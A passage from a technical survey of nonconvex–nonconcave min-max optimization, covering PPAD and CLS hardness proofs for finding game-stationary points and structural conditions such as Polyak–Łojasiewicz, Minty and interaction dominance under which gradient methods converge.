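over all lists of d + 1 choices of y. For the function with two peaks, d = 1 and the best list is −π and π. Against that list the minimising player faces the larger of 1 − 0.2πx and 1 + 0.2πx, whose minimum is 1, at x = 0. The order of play is now max-min, but the value is the original min-max.

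*EXOTIC* (2025) uses a reformulation of this kind to look for global solutions. The problem in x is now convex, so a solver can handle it reliably, but the search over lists is still nonconcave and has d + 1 times as many variables as y. Solving the convex problem for an optimal list may also give the wrong x. For x²y² with both variables between −1 and 1, the min-max is 0, and a list containing only y = 0 attains it. Every x then solves the convex problem, including x = 1, where Φ is 1.

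## An arbitrary smooth function on a box: proofs that stationary points are hard to find

If f is an arbitrary smooth function of both variables, the weakest sensible goal is an approximate game-stationary point. Every local saddle point and every local minimax point is game-stationary, so a method that cannot find game-stationary points cannot find those either. Zhang and colleagues, and others, proved in 2026 that finding an approximate game-stationary point of a nonconvex–concave problem takes on the order of 1/ε^(5/2) queries in the worst case. Without concavity in y, the number of queries can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

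Let each player choose d numbers between 0 and 1. On this box, we can check game stationarity one coordinate at a time by multiplying the slope by how far the player can move in the direction that benefits them. For example, if f has slope 0.5 in x₁ and x₁ = 0.01, the minimising player can gain only about 0.005 by lowering x₁ to 0, which is acceptable for ε = 0.005.

Because the definition of a game-stationary pair allows for the walls of the box, such a pair can have a nonzero gradient. The function x + y has slope 1 in both variables everywhere, so its gradient is never zero, but the pair (0, 1) is game-stationary. A game-stationary pair always exists, whereas Daskalakis and colleagues proved that deciding whether a smooth function on a box has a point with a gradient close to zero is NP-hard, even at a fixed accuracy of 1/24.

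### Why a stationary pair exists

One step of gradient descent ascent maps each pair in the box to a pair in the box, and this map is continuous when f is smooth. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the map has a fixed point. Its fixed points are exactly the game-stationary pairs, so at least one such pair exists.

The theorem is easy to prove for a single variable. If M maps the interval from 0 to 1 into itself, M(z) − z is at least zero at z = 0 and at most zero at z = 1, so it equals zero somewhere in the interval. On the unit square, (x − y)² has no saddle point, but every pair with x = y is game-stationary.

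The theorem gives no fast way to find the point. Iterating the map may cycle, as in matching pennies, and a grid search is feasible only with a handful of variables. In minimisation, on the order of 1/ε² queries suffice in any number of dimensions because f falls at every step, but a minimax problem has no quantity that falls in this way.

### PPAD, PLS and CLS

Complexity theorists call a problem easy if some algorithm solves it in time polynomial in the length of its description, and write P for the class of easy problems. To show that a problem is hard, they usually prove that a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in some class they believe to be hard. The problem is then called hard for that class, and complete for the class if it also belongs to it.

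NP-hardness is the best-known example, but it almost certainly cannot be proved here. Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues explain in *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (2020) that a problem whose solutions always exist and are easy to check cannot be NP-hard unless NP = co-NP, which few theorists believe. The paper describes smaller classes for such problems, each based on a reason why a solution must exist.

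PPAD is based on the End-of-the-Line problem, which has 2ⁿ nodes, each with at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out. Node 1 has an arrow going out but none coming in. The task is to find any other node where a line starts or ends. One must exist because the line from node 1 cannot return to a node it has already visited. Node 1 has no arrow coming in, and the line has already used the only arrow into each later node. Since there are finitely many nodes, the line must end.

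The difficulty is that the input describes the graph only through two short programs, which compute the next and the previous node for any given node. With n = 100 there are about 10³⁰ nodes, and following a line of that length at a billion nodes per second would take 40 trillion years. PPAD contains every problem that reduces to this one. Finding approximate Brouwer fixed points is PPAD-complete, and so is finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game in which the players' interests are not exactly opposed.

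PLS is based on local search. Each of 2ⁿ candidates has a value, and a program computes one neighbour for each. The task is to find a candidate whose neighbour does not have a lower value. Such a candidate exists because the value cannot fall forever, but the descent may pass through exponentially many candidates before reaching one.

CLS is the intersection of PPAD and PLS. A typical CLS problem is a version of End-of-the-Line in which every node also has a number that increases along the line. Finding a point where gradient descent on a box stops is in both PPAD and PLS, since these points are fixed points of a continuous map and f decreases along the way. Fearnley and colleagues proved that finding such a point is CLS-complete, even on the unit square.

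This does not contradict the guarantee of 1/ε² queries. In that problem the input contains ε written in binary, so 100 digits are enough to specify ε = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which makes 1/ε² equal to 2²⁰⁰. Minimisation is hard only when ε is exponentially small, whereas minimax problems are already hard when 1/ε is polynomial in d.

There are two reasons to believe that CLS is hard. First, the task "solve at least one of these two instances", with one instance from PPAD and one from PLS, belongs to both classes and therefore to CLS. If CLS were easy, we could always solve at least one instance of any such pair. Second, the hardness of CLS follows from an assumption used in cryptography. The hardness of CLS is still unproven, however, and a proof that PPAD ≠ P would also settle whether P = NP.

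### Constraints that tie the players together

Daskalakis and colleagues published the first hardness proof for approximate stationary pairs in 2021. In their problems, the permitted pairs (x, y) form a polytope, a region with flat faces, so the constraints can link x and y, for example by keeping every xᵢ within 0.01 of yᵢ. They proved that finding such a stationary pair is PPAD-complete, and that any method that learns about f only through queries needs a number of queries exponential in at least one of d, 1/ε, L and the greatest steepness of f.

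A much shorter proof by Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints*, makes the role of the tie visible. It starts from a linear variational inequality. Given a matrix D and a vector c, let F(z) = Dz + c. The task is to find a z in the box with

F(z)·(z′ − z) ≥ 0 for every z′ in the box.

If F were the gradient of a function, z would be a stationary point of that function. F need not be a gradient, however, and in general the task is PPAD-hard even at a fixed accuracy. Now let

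f(x, y) = (x − y)·F(x).

Its gradient in x is F(x) + Dᵀ(x − y), and its gradient in y is −F(x). When x and y are close together, the term Dᵀ(x − y) is small, so the minimising player moves x and the maximising player moves y in roughly the same direction, −F(x). The two variables therefore move together, even though the players have opposite aims, and can stop only near a solution of the variational inequality.

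An example with one variable per player shows why x and y are tied together. Let F(z) = 1/3 − z, for which the variational inequality has solutions 0, 1/3 and 1. Suppose the tie keeps x and y within 0.01 of each other, and both start near 2/3. Both players then gain by increasing their variables. If y gets 0.01 ahead, it cannot increase further until x does, and both variables stop at 1, which is a solution. Without the tie, they can also stop at x = 2/3 and y = 1, where the slope in x is zero and y is at its upper bound, even though 2/3 is not a solution.

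This f is linear in y, so it is concave in y. With independent constraints, where each player's permitted set does not depend on the other's choice, methods for nonconvex–concave problems would find a stationary pair in polynomially many queries. The 2021 proof uses a function of the same form, so its exponential bound holds even for nonconvex–concave f. Bernasconi and colleagues conclude in their 2026 query-bound paper that the 2021 result depends fundamentally on the joint constraints.

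The 2024 paper also gives a hard example that would be one of the easiest problems in the field if the constraints were independent. Let f(x, y) = x·F(y), which is linear in each variable, and require the maximising player to choose y = x while the minimising player may move freely. The slope in x is then F(x), and finding a stationary pair is again PPAD-hard.

In most applications, each player's constraints do not depend on the other player's choice. For example, the changes an attacker may make to an image do not depend on the classifier's weights. Whether finding stationary points is hard in this case remained open until 2026.

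### Independent constraints

Proofs that Nash equilibria are hard to find often make one player imitate the other. One player chooses a and wants it close to F(b), while the other chooses b and wants it close to a, so both can be satisfied only where a is close to F(a). This works because the players have separate objectives. In a minimax problem, a term that rewards the maximising player for keeping y near x rewards the minimising player equally for moving x away from y.

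In *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (February 2026), Bernasconi and Castiglioni solved the problem by dropping the requirement that x and y be close. Instead, they used the distance between x and y to carry a signal.

The signals belong to a network of logic gates, in which each node has the value 0, 1 or "undecided". A NOR gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 0, and 0 if either input is 1. A PURIFY gate copies a definite input to its two outputs. If its input is undecided, at least one output must still be definite. The network needs the third value because it may contain loops that feed a signal back to itself inverted. Finding values that satisfy every gate is PPAD-complete.

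For each node the players hold n pairs of vectors, x₁, …, xₙ and y₁, …, yₙ. The node has the value 1 if the total squared distance between the pairs is above a threshold, 0 if it is below a slightly lower one, and is undecided in between. Let s, between 0 and 1, be the value that the node should have according to the gate that feeds it. The node then adds to f the terms

s·Σᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)·F(xᵢ) + Σᵢ Mᵢ|xᵢ − yᵢ|²,

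where F comes from a linear variational inequality and the weights Mᵢ are evenly spaced from a negative number to a positive one.

Suppose that s = 0, so only the squared distances remain. In a single coordinate with Mᵢ positive and x above y, the minimising player lowers x towards y, while the maximising player lowers y to increase the distance. Once y reaches the boundary at 0, it can go no lower, and x decreases until it equals y. If Mᵢ is negative, y moves towards x and x moves away, with the same outcome. So x and y coincide at a stationary pair, and the node has the value 0, as required.

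When s = 1, the distance has to be large. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the first sum has a stationary pair with x = y, although ideally it would have none. Any smooth function that is zero whenever x = y has opposite slopes in x and y there, so both players try to move in the same direction, and there is a point where neither can. Bernasconi and Castiglioni therefore made these stationary pairs hard to find. If xᵢ and yᵢ are close together at a stationary pair in a suitable copy, xᵢ solves the variational inequality. If this never happens, the distances are large and the node has the value 1.

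Any stationary pair therefore gives a solution to either the network or the variational inequality. Both encode the same End-of-the-Line problem, so either solution is enough to solve it.

There are n copies because a node's distance also affects the gates that the node feeds, which in effect adds an unknown amount Δ to every Mᵢ. If Mᵢ + Δ is large, the chase outweighs the variational inequality. With many evenly spaced weights, some Mᵢ nearly cancels Δ, provided Δ lies within their range.

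It does, because the distance in copy i is at most of order 1/|Mᵢ + Δ|. The sum of these distances over the copies grows like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is only about 14 after a million terms. Δ depends on such sums, so it grows like the logarithm of n, while the range of the weights grows in proportion to n.

The problem is therefore PPAD-hard even when L, 1/ε and the steepness of f are all polynomial in d. Daskalakis and colleagues had already shown that it belongs to PPAD, so it is PPAD-complete. This also makes it unlikely that the problem has a general measure of progress like the value of f in minimisation, which falls as the method proceeds. If an easily computed quantity fell at every step of an easily computed method, for every smooth f, the problem would also belong to PLS. All of PPAD would then lie inside PLS, which theorists do not believe.

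### A bound on queries that needs no assumption

The February proof gives no lower bound on the number of queries, because an algorithm that knows the network of gates could, with enough computing time, solve it without making any.

In May 2026, Bernasconi and colleagues closed the loophole by adding gates whose behaviour an algorithm can learn only by querying them. They also replaced the linear variational inequality, which an algorithm can solve with polynomially many queries, with a Brouwer fixed-point problem. Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis had proved in 1989 that finding Brouwer fixed points can take exponentially many queries. Answering one query about f or its gradient takes only polynomially many queries to the gates, so a method that needed few queries to f would contradict the lower bound on queries to the gates.

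The theorem covers functions on [0, 1]^d × [0, 1]^d whose steepness and smoothness constants are at most 1. When ε is small enough but still only inversely polynomial in d, every algorithm needs at least about 2^(d^c) queries in the worst case, for some constant c > 0. Unlimited computation between queries does not help, and neither does access to second derivatives or derivatives of any fixed higher order.

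The growth is exponential only in a weak sense. The sizes in the paper give c = 1/36, and d^(1/36) is only about 1.5 when d is a million. The theorem rules out a polynomial guarantee but implies little for any particular number of variables. It also leaves open whether a polynomial number of queries, such as d^(1/ε), suffices for each fixed ε.

### Quadratic functions and teams

The functions in these proofs contain a whole network of gates, but the problem is hard even for quadratic functions, as two groups showed independently in June 2026. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proves PPAD-hardness even if every term is a constant, a multiple of one variable or a multiple of the product of two different variables, and each variable appears in at most three terms. The result cannot extend to polynomials of degree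 1, for which the problem is easy.

The proof first replaces the smooth gates with polynomials of degree 3. The remaining cubic terms have to go as well, and the device for removing them resembles the one that turns the largest of several losses into a minimax problem. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, use the fact that x³, for x between 0 and 1, is close to the highest of its tangents at a grid of points p:

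x³ ≈ max over p of (3p²x − 2p³).

An extra player variable holds a weight for each tangent to x³, and at a stationary pair nearly all the weight is on the best tangent. Each weight times its tangent has degree at most 2. For example, with a grid spacing of 0.1 and x = 0.52, the best tangent is at p = 0.5. Its slope is 0.75, while the slope of x³ at x is 0.81. A finer grid reduces this error.

Anagnostides and colleagues apply their result to games between two teams, where teammates share a payoff but randomise independently. The payoff is linear in each player's probabilities but contains products of teammates' probabilities, so it is not convex in teammates' probabilities taken together. Finding an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for two players against two, even when 1/ε is polynomial in the size of the game.

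With two or more minimising players against one maximising player, the problem is only CLS-complete, and that hardness requires exponentially small ε. This is consistent with the results for other classes, since a single maximising player makes f linear in y, and nonconvex–concave problems can be solved in time polynomial in 1/ε. With one player on each side, the game is an ordinary matrix game, which linear programming solves exactly in polynomial time.

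### One variable per player

The other proofs for independent constraints all need many variables. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding a stationary point is CLS-hard even on the unit square, where each player chooses a single number, when ε may be exponentially small.

The proof divides a large square into small tiles and lays paths across it that only go right or up. It sets the values of f on and around each path so that gradient descent ascent has approximate fixed points only at the path's ends. The paths encode the lines in the CLS version of End-of-the-Line, where numbers rise along each line. One line must start at a point that does not count as a solution, so its path begins in a corner of the square, where the boundary needs separate treatment.

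A construction with a single path also shows that every deterministic method needs at least order 1/√ε queries, in the worst case, to find a pair that one step of gradient descent ascent moves by less than ε. For the measure used on the box above, slope times remaining room, the same construction gives a lower bound of only order 1/ε^(1/3). Grid search takes order 1/ε² queries for the first measure, far more than the lower bound of order 1/√ε.

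With one player and one variable, bisection finds a stationary point in order log(1/ε) steps. Adding a one-variable opponent rules out such a guarantee, but adding a second variable to minimisation has a similar effect. Minimisation on the unit square is also CLS-hard, and Stephen Vavasis proved in 1993 that it takes at least order 1/√ε queries. These proofs therefore do not show that minimax problems are harder than minimisation in two dimensions. The exact difficulty of the two-dimensional minimax problem lies somewhere between CLS and PPAD.

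### Which results rest on PPAD ≠ P

| Date | Constraints and function | What the proof rules out | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | tied; f may be linear in y | time polynomial in d and 1/ε | PPAD ≠ P |
| 2021 | tied; f may be linear in y | polynomially many queries | none |
| February 2026 | independent; smooth f | time polynomial in d and 1/ε | PPAD ≠ P |
| May 2026 | independent; smooth f | polynomially many queries | none |
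| June 2026 | independent; quadratic f | time polynomial in d and 1/ε | PPAD ≠ P |
| October 2026 | independent; one variable each | time polynomial in the number of digits of ε | CLS is not contained in P |
| October 2026 | independent; one variable each | fewer than order 1/√ε queries by a deterministic method | none |

Quadratic functions show why both kinds of result are needed. The gradient of a quadratic function of 2d variables is linear apart from a constant, so 2d + 1 well-chosen queries determine it everywhere. For d = 1,000, that is 2,001 queries. Any hardness beyond that must come from the computation, and proving it without assumptions would mean proving P ≠ NP. The results on queries need no assumptions, but they don't apply to methods that use the formula for f.

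### Worst cases and an easier target

Bernasconi and Castiglioni present their theorem as a more fundamental reason for the difficulty of training generative adversarial networks. It shows that, if PPAD ≠ P, no efficient method can have a guarantee for every smooth f. It does not show that a network's objective resembles the hard functions, which would also be needed to explain a failed training run. Even the smallest instances in the February construction have at least 2⁶⁴ copies per node and ε below 2⁻¹⁴⁰. The results for quadratic functions weaken this objection somewhat, since hard functions can have short formulas. But hardness for a class does not imply hardness for members with additional structure, and some kinds of structure do make nonconcave problems tractable.

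Another way to avoid the hardness is to change what counts as a solution. Kalavasis and colleagues mention tractable alternatives that resemble correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a third party draws a pair (x, y) at random and tells each player only their own part, and neither player gains on average by departing from the part they were told.

A weak version of this idea follows from the averaging argument for convex–concave problems. Part of that argument holds for every differentiable f and applies to each player separately. If we run gradient descent ascent for T steps and draw one of the visited pairs at random, then to first order neither player can gain more than order 1/√T on average by moving towards any one fixed alternative. Reaching accuracy ε therefore takes order 1/ε² queries, as in minimisation, times a factor polynomial in d.

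In matching pennies, gradient descent ascent cycles through eight points that together meet this condition exactly. The averages of x, y and xy over the cycle are all zero, so neither player could gain by switching to a fixed alternative. Yet none of the eight points is game-stationary. The condition describes only the cycle as a whole, so an engineer who has to release one classifier still does not know which x to choose.

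## Nonconcave problems with structure that methods can use

The exponential lower bound for finding game-stationary points applies to smooth functions in general. If f has more structure, a method may need far fewer queries, even when f is not concave in y. Researchers found most of the useful conditions by examining the convergence proofs for easier classes and keeping only the part of convexity or concavity that the proofs use.

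### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition in y

When f is strongly concave in y, a small slope in y means that the best response is near, and the proof that Φ is smooth relies mainly on this fact. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition preserves it. It requires that, for some μ > 0 and all x and y,

½|∂f/∂y|² ≥ μ(Φ(x) − f(x, y)).

If the slope in y is zero, the right side must be zero too. Every stationary y is therefore a global maximum.

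For example, let g(u) = u² + 3 sin²u. Its second derivative ranges from −4 to 8, so g is not convex, but its slope is zero only at u = 0. The function f(x, y) = −g(y − x) is not concave in y, yet it satisfies the PŁ condition with μ = 0.17. For a nonconstant function of one variable on a closed interval, Mourrat (2026) proves in *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics* that the maximising player's PŁ condition holds exactly when the second derivative is negative wherever the slope is zero.

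Best responses need not be unique. For f(x, y) = x(y₁ + y₂) − ½(y₁ + y₂)², every y with y₁ + y₂ = x is a best response. The resulting Φ(x) = ½x² has no kink, unlike Φ in the cake problem, where multiple best responses at the even cut created one.

Any y lies within |∂f/∂y|/μ of some best response, because continuous gradient ascent from y reaches a maximum along a path no longer than that. Let y be a best response to x. When x moves to x′, the slope at y becomes at most L|x′ − x|, so some best response y′ to x′ lies within κ|x′ − x| of y. As x′ approaches x, y′ approaches y, so the proof of Danskin's theorem still works. Φ therefore has a gradient everywhere and is smooth with a constant of order κL.

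Methods for strongly concave problems can then work with little change. In *Solving Non-Convex Non-Concave Min-Max Games Under Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, Sanjabi, Razaviyayn and Lee (2018) showed that a method with several ascent steps per descent step finds a stationary pair in about 1/ε² iterations. *Faster Single-loop Algorithms for Minimax Optimization without Strong Concavity* (2021) reduced the dependence on κ with smoothed gradient descent ascent, which finds a point where the gradient of Φ has norm at most ε in on the order of κLΔ/ε² queries. With noisy gradients, its bound is on the order of κ²/ε⁴.

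When the gradients are exact, strong concavity allows the query count to scale with √κ instead of κ. Pan and Li proved in *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex–PŁ Minimax Optimization* (August 2026) that this improvement is impossible under the PŁ condition alone, because every deterministic first-order method needs order κLΔ/ε² queries in the worst case. With L = Δ = 1, κ = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is 1,000,000 queries, compared with 100,000 if κ were replaced by √κ, leaving out constants.

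The same difference appears in plain minimisation, where gradient descent already has the optimal order of complexity under the PŁ condition, so momentum cannot improve it. The minimax lower bound again uses a chain of x-coordinates with a block of y-coordinates in each link. Under strong concavity, a useful block has only about √κ coordinates. Pan and Li construct blocks of N coordinates whose PŁ constant is of order 1/N, so each block can have about κ coordinates.

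The condition allows the function to curve upward in y, but every stationary y must be a global maximizer. The function sin(x + y) violates the condition because its slope in y is also zero where its value is −1. The function 0.2xy − cos y violates it too, because it has two peaks in y.

### The same condition for both players

The two-sided PŁ condition adds the corresponding inequality for the minimising player:

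½|∂f/∂x|² ≥ μₓ(f(x, y) − min over x′ of f(x′, y)).

If both slopes are zero, each player's choice is now globally optimal against the other's. Every stationary pair is therefore a saddle point, as in convex–concave problems.

Zero-sum linear–quadratic control is the standard example. A state vector s evolves in discrete time, and at each step a controller adds −Xs to it and an adversary adds Ys. The controller chooses the matrix X, and the adversary chooses the matrix Y. The payoff is the sum over time of the squared length of the state plus the squared length of the controller's input, minus a multiple of the squared length of the adversary's input at each step.

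This payoff is not convex in X. Suppose the adversary does nothing, and one choice of X turns the state (s₁, s₂) into (4s₂, 0) while another turns it into (0, 4s₁). Either choice brings every state to zero in two steps, so both have a finite cost. Their average turns (s₁, s₂) into (2s₂, 2s₁), which doubles the length of the state at every step and makes the cost infinite. PŁ inequalities still hold for both players under suitable limits on the two matrices. The constants depend on the system staying stable, so a convergence proof must also show that the algorithm's iterates never leave the stable region.

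A simpler example is a quadratic game with curvature in only some directions. *Faster Stochastic Algorithms for Minimax Optimization under Polyak–Łojasiewicz Conditions* (2023) tests its methods on such games, with ten variables per player and curvature in five directions. The coupling has to stay within the curved directions, because otherwise one player could gain without limit along a flat direction.

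With both inequalities, the error falls exponentially. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) proves this for alternating gradient descent ascent on bounded sets, using a suitable version of the condition. The proof does not track the distance to a saddle point. It tracks

Φ(x) − min Φ + (1/10)(Φ(x) − f(x, y)),

which combines how far x is from optimal with how far y is from a best response. After T steps this quantity is at most a constant times exp(−μₓμ²T/(160L³)). With L = 1 and both PŁ constants equal to 0.1, a thousandfold reduction takes about 1.1 million steps. On a strongly convex–strongly concave problem with the same constants, gradient descent ascent reduces the distance a thousandfold in about 1,400.

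The step sizes in that theorem make x move much more slowly than y. *Convergence Rates of Two-Time-Scale Gradient Descent-Ascent Dynamics for Solving Nonconvex Min-Max Problems* (2021) also relies on different speeds to prove exponential convergence in continuous time. A two-sided PŁ function resembles a strongly convex–strongly concave one in many ways, which gives some reason to hope that different speeds are unnecessary.

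Mourrat showed in February 2026 that gradient descent ascent can fail to converge when both players move at equal speeds. Near the origin, the counterexample is the quadratic game (c/2)x² + xy − (c/2)y² with c ≈ 0.25, on which the players spiral inwards. Further out, Mourrat changes the function so that continuous gradient descent ascent preserves the sum of the fourth powers of the coordinates after a rotation by 22.5 degrees. From a region of starting points, the players then circle the saddle point forever. The same happens in a modified version that is strongly convex in x. The distance proof fails because the PŁ condition does not make F monotone, so the players can drift away from the solution during part of each cycle. The theorem covers continuous motion, and Mourrat leaves discrete steps to future work.

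### Conditions relative to one solution

Convexity in x and concavity in y make F monotone, which is an inequality between every two pairs z and z′. The extragradient proof needs it only between the current pair and a solution. The Minty condition therefore requires a single pair z* with

F(z)·(z − z*) ≥ 0 for every z.

Here is how the proof uses it. Let w = z − ηF(z) be the trial point. The identity behind the 1/T rate for averages, combined with smoothness, shows that one extragradient step satisfies

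|z_new − z*|² ≤ |z − z*|² − 2ηF(w)·(w − z*) − η²(1 − η²L²)|F(z)|².

The Minty condition makes the middle term at most zero, so the distance to z* never grows when η < 1/L. With η = 1/(√2·L), summing over T steps bounds the smallest gradient norm encountered by 2LR/√T, where R is the initial distance to z*. The method therefore needs order 1/ε² queries to reach a gradient norm of ε. On constrained problems, *Non-Monotone Variational Inequalities* (2024) shows that the iterates stay bounded and accumulate only at solutions.

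The function f(x, y) = g(x) + bxy − g(y), with g(u) = u² + 3 sin²u as before, satisfies the condition with z* = 0 for every b. The coupling terms cancel in F(z)·z, leaving xg′(x) + yg′(y), and neither term is negative. However, f need not satisfy the PŁ condition. When b = 1 and y = −3, f has three stationary points in x, one of which is a local maximum.

The Minty condition is still strong, because it fails for every problem without a saddle point. Setting y = y* shows that f(x, y*) never falls along any straight line leading away from x*. Similarly, setting x = x* shows that f(x*, y) never rises along any straight line leading away from y*, so z* must be a saddle point.

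*Efficient Methods for Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization* (2020) introduced a weaker version, the weak Minty condition:

F(z)·(z − z*) ≥ −ν|F(z)|² for every z.

It allows the field to point away from z* by a limited amount. To compensate, the extragradient method can use a long trial step γ and a short real step α. If γ ≤ 1/L, the same kind of calculation gives

|z_new − z*|² ≤ |z − z*|² − α(γ − 2ν − α)|F(w)|².

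The distance decreases if γ exceeds 2ν + α, which is possible whenever ν < 1/(2L). The smallest gradient norm is again of order 1/√T. *Accelerated Algorithms for Constrained Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization and Comonotone Inclusion* (2022) lists this rate for both unconstrained and constrained variants.

The function f(x, y) = −½x² + 2xy + ½y² is concave in the minimizing variable x and convex in the maximizing variable y, the reverse of the convex-concave case. It satisfies the weak condition with ν = 0.2, because F(z)·z = −|z|² and |F(z)|² = 5|z|². Since L = √5, ν is just below the limit 1/(2L) ≈ 0.224. With a trial step of γ = 0.447 and a real step of α = 0.024, extragradient reduces the distance to the origin by a factor of 1,000 in about 1,700 steps. If the two steps are equal, it diverges at every step size.

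Methods usually handle noisy gradients by shrinking the step sizes over time, but the guarantee needs a long trial step and is lost once γ falls below 2ν. In *Solving stochastic weak Minty variational inequalities without increasing batch size*, Pethick, Fercoq and colleagues (2023) therefore keep the trial step fixed and shrink only the real one, which requires one additional gradient per iteration. They prove that the method converges with probability one.

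Both conditions relate the gradient field at every point to one solution, which nobody knows in advance. They are hard to check for a neural network, and they suit problems with one dominant solution better than problems with several local ones.

### Strong coupling between the players

In the last example the coupling term 2xy is what makes convergence possible, since without it each player would simply run away from the origin. Grimmer, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *The Landscape of the Proximal Point Method for Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization*, turned this effect into a general condition for the proximal point method. From (x, y), the method moves to the solution (u, v) of

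min over u, max over v of f(u, v) + (p/2)|u − x|² − (p/2)|v − y|².

From a point (x, y), the proximal point method moves to the saddle point of an inner game, which minimizes over u and maximizes over v the function f(u, v) + (p/2)‖u − x‖² − (p/2)‖v − y‖². Let ρ bound how strongly f can curve downward in x or upward in y. If p > ρ, the inner game is strongly convex–strongly concave. Its value as a function of x and y is called the saddle envelope, and it has the same stationary points as f. One proximal point step on f equals one step of gradient descent ascent on the envelope with step size 1/p, so a convergence proof for gradient descent ascent carries over to the proximal point method if the envelope is strongly convex–strongly concave.

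For one variable per player, let a, b and c be the second derivative of f in x, the second derivative in y and the mixed one. The envelope has the required curvature if, for some fixed m > 0,

a + c²/(p − b) ≥ m and −b + c²/(p + a) ≥ m at every pair.

The added terms come from the maximising player's response to a change in x. If x moves by u, that player can gain c²u²/(2(p − b)) by adjusting y within the inner game, which gives the minimising player's problem upward curvature. Grimmer and colleagues call the condition interaction dominance. Under it, with p = 2ρ and a suitably damped step, each iteration multiplies the squared distance to the unique stationary point by at most 1 − 1/(2ρ/m + 1)². If only the inequality for y holds, the envelope is nonconvex–strongly concave, and a variant of the method needs order 1/ε² iterations, provided its y-iterates stay bounded.

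For −½x² + 2xy + ½y² with p = 3, both expressions equal 1. Repeating the full proximal step diverges, but repeating any fraction of it below 0.8 converges. If m is zero or negative in a quadratic example of this kind, no fraction converges, so the condition is sharp.

To show what happens as coupling grows, Grimmer and colleagues use the family

f(x, y) = q(x) + Axy − q(y), where q(u) = (u + 3)(u + 1)(u − 1)(u − 3).

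The quartic q is W-shaped, with minima at u = ±√5 (about ±2.24) and a local maximum at zero, where its second derivative is −20. With p = 40, the proximal point method behaves in three ways.

At A = 1 the players barely affect each other. The method has four attracting stationary points, one near each combination of x = ±2.24 and y = ±2.24, and the starting point determines which one it reaches. Grimmer and colleagues prove local convergence for weak coupling in general, provided that x starts at a local minimum of the objective for some fixed y and y starts at a local maximum for some fixed x.

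Once A exceeds about 7.1, the origin is the only stationary point. Near the origin, a full proximal step multiplies the distance from it by 1/√(¼ + A²/1600). For A = 10 this factor is 1.79, so the players move away from the origin. Far from the origin, the quartic terms push them back inwards. Every path that Grimmer and colleagues plotted ends in the same cycle.

For A = 100, the factor is 0.39 and all the plotted paths converge to the origin. At this value of A, interaction dominance holds wherever both variables are below about 6.3 in absolute value, which covers the plotted region. The origin changes from repelling nearby paths to attracting them at A ≈ 35.

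Other methods pass through the same stages at different values of A, or never reach the last one:

| Method | A = 1 | A = 10 | A = 100 | A = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal point | one of four points | cycle | origin | origin |
| Extragradient | nearby point | cycle | cycle | origin |
| Alternating gradient descent ascent | nearby point | cycle | cycle | cycle |

Simultaneous gradient descent ascent also cycles, and its cycle widens as A grows. *Limiting Behaviors of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization via Continuous-Time Systems* (Grimmer, Lu and colleagues, 2022) shows that the cycle of extragradient with a fixed step size of 0.002 shrinks into the origin at A ≈ 165. The paper also shows that, for small steps of size s, coupling of strength c adds about sc²/2 to each player's effective curvature under extragradient and subtracts the same amount under gradient descent ascent.

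Convergence to the origin is a mixed success. With y fixed at 0, f has a local maximum at x = 0, where the minimising player wants a minimum, and with x fixed at 0, f has a local minimum at y = 0, where the maximising player wants a maximum. At A = 100, x = 0 does minimise Φ, but f is 0 at the origin and the maximising player could raise it to 25 by moving to y = ±√5. Grimmer and colleagues warn that coupling can attract extragradient to points that are not even local minimax points.

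The condition is also hard to satisfy in high dimensions, because the coupling has to outweigh the wrong curvature in every direction where it occurs. Each iteration requires solving a game.

### A small set of choices for the maximising player

If the maximising player's set Y contained only one point, the problem would be plain minimisation. *Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization with a Small Maximization Domain* (Ostrovskii, Barazandeh and Razaviyayn, 2021) examines how far this simplicity extends when Y is small but has more than one point. The method replaces f with its Taylor expansion in y around a fixed point ŷ and solves the resulting problem.

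The expansion of order 0 ignores y altogether. Order 1 makes f linear in y, so the maximum has a formula. Over a ball of radius r around ŷ it is

f(x, ŷ) + r|∂f/∂y(x, ŷ)|.

At order 2, the function is quadratic, and a method can maximise it globally over a ball even when it is not concave. From order 3 on, this maximisation is intractable in general.

Let D be the diameter of Y. An expansion of order k changes f, and so Φ, by at most order D^(k+1). As with the penalty for concave problems, an error of δ in Φ can change the gradient of its Moreau envelope by order √δ. To keep that change below ε, D^(k+1) must be of order ε², which gives

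D of order ε^(2/(k+1)).

D can be of order ε for k = 1 and ε^(2/3) for k = 2. For k = 0, a different argument, based on how little the x-gradient varies over Y, also allows D of order ε. Ostrovskii and colleagues construct examples in which the replacement fails when D is much larger, so these limits are close to the best possible.

| Order of expansion | Permitted diameter | Order of queries | With ε = 0.01 |
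|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | ε | 1/ε² | diameter 0.01; 10,000 queries |
| 2 | ε^(2/3) | 1/ε^(13/3) | diameter 0.046; 460 million queries |

The figures leave out constants, and order 2 also requires Y to be a ball and access to higher derivatives.

Adversarial training fits this setting when the altered images must look the same as the originals. Another example is sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to have a low loss even after the worst small change y to its weights x. It minimises the maximum of ℓ(x + y) over |y| ≤ r, and the first-order expansion turns this into minimising ℓ(x) + r|∇ℓ(x)|.

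However, the permitted diameter of Y depends on the accuracy. In applications this diameter is usually fixed, so the theorem guarantees accuracy only down to a certain level, which more computation does not lower.

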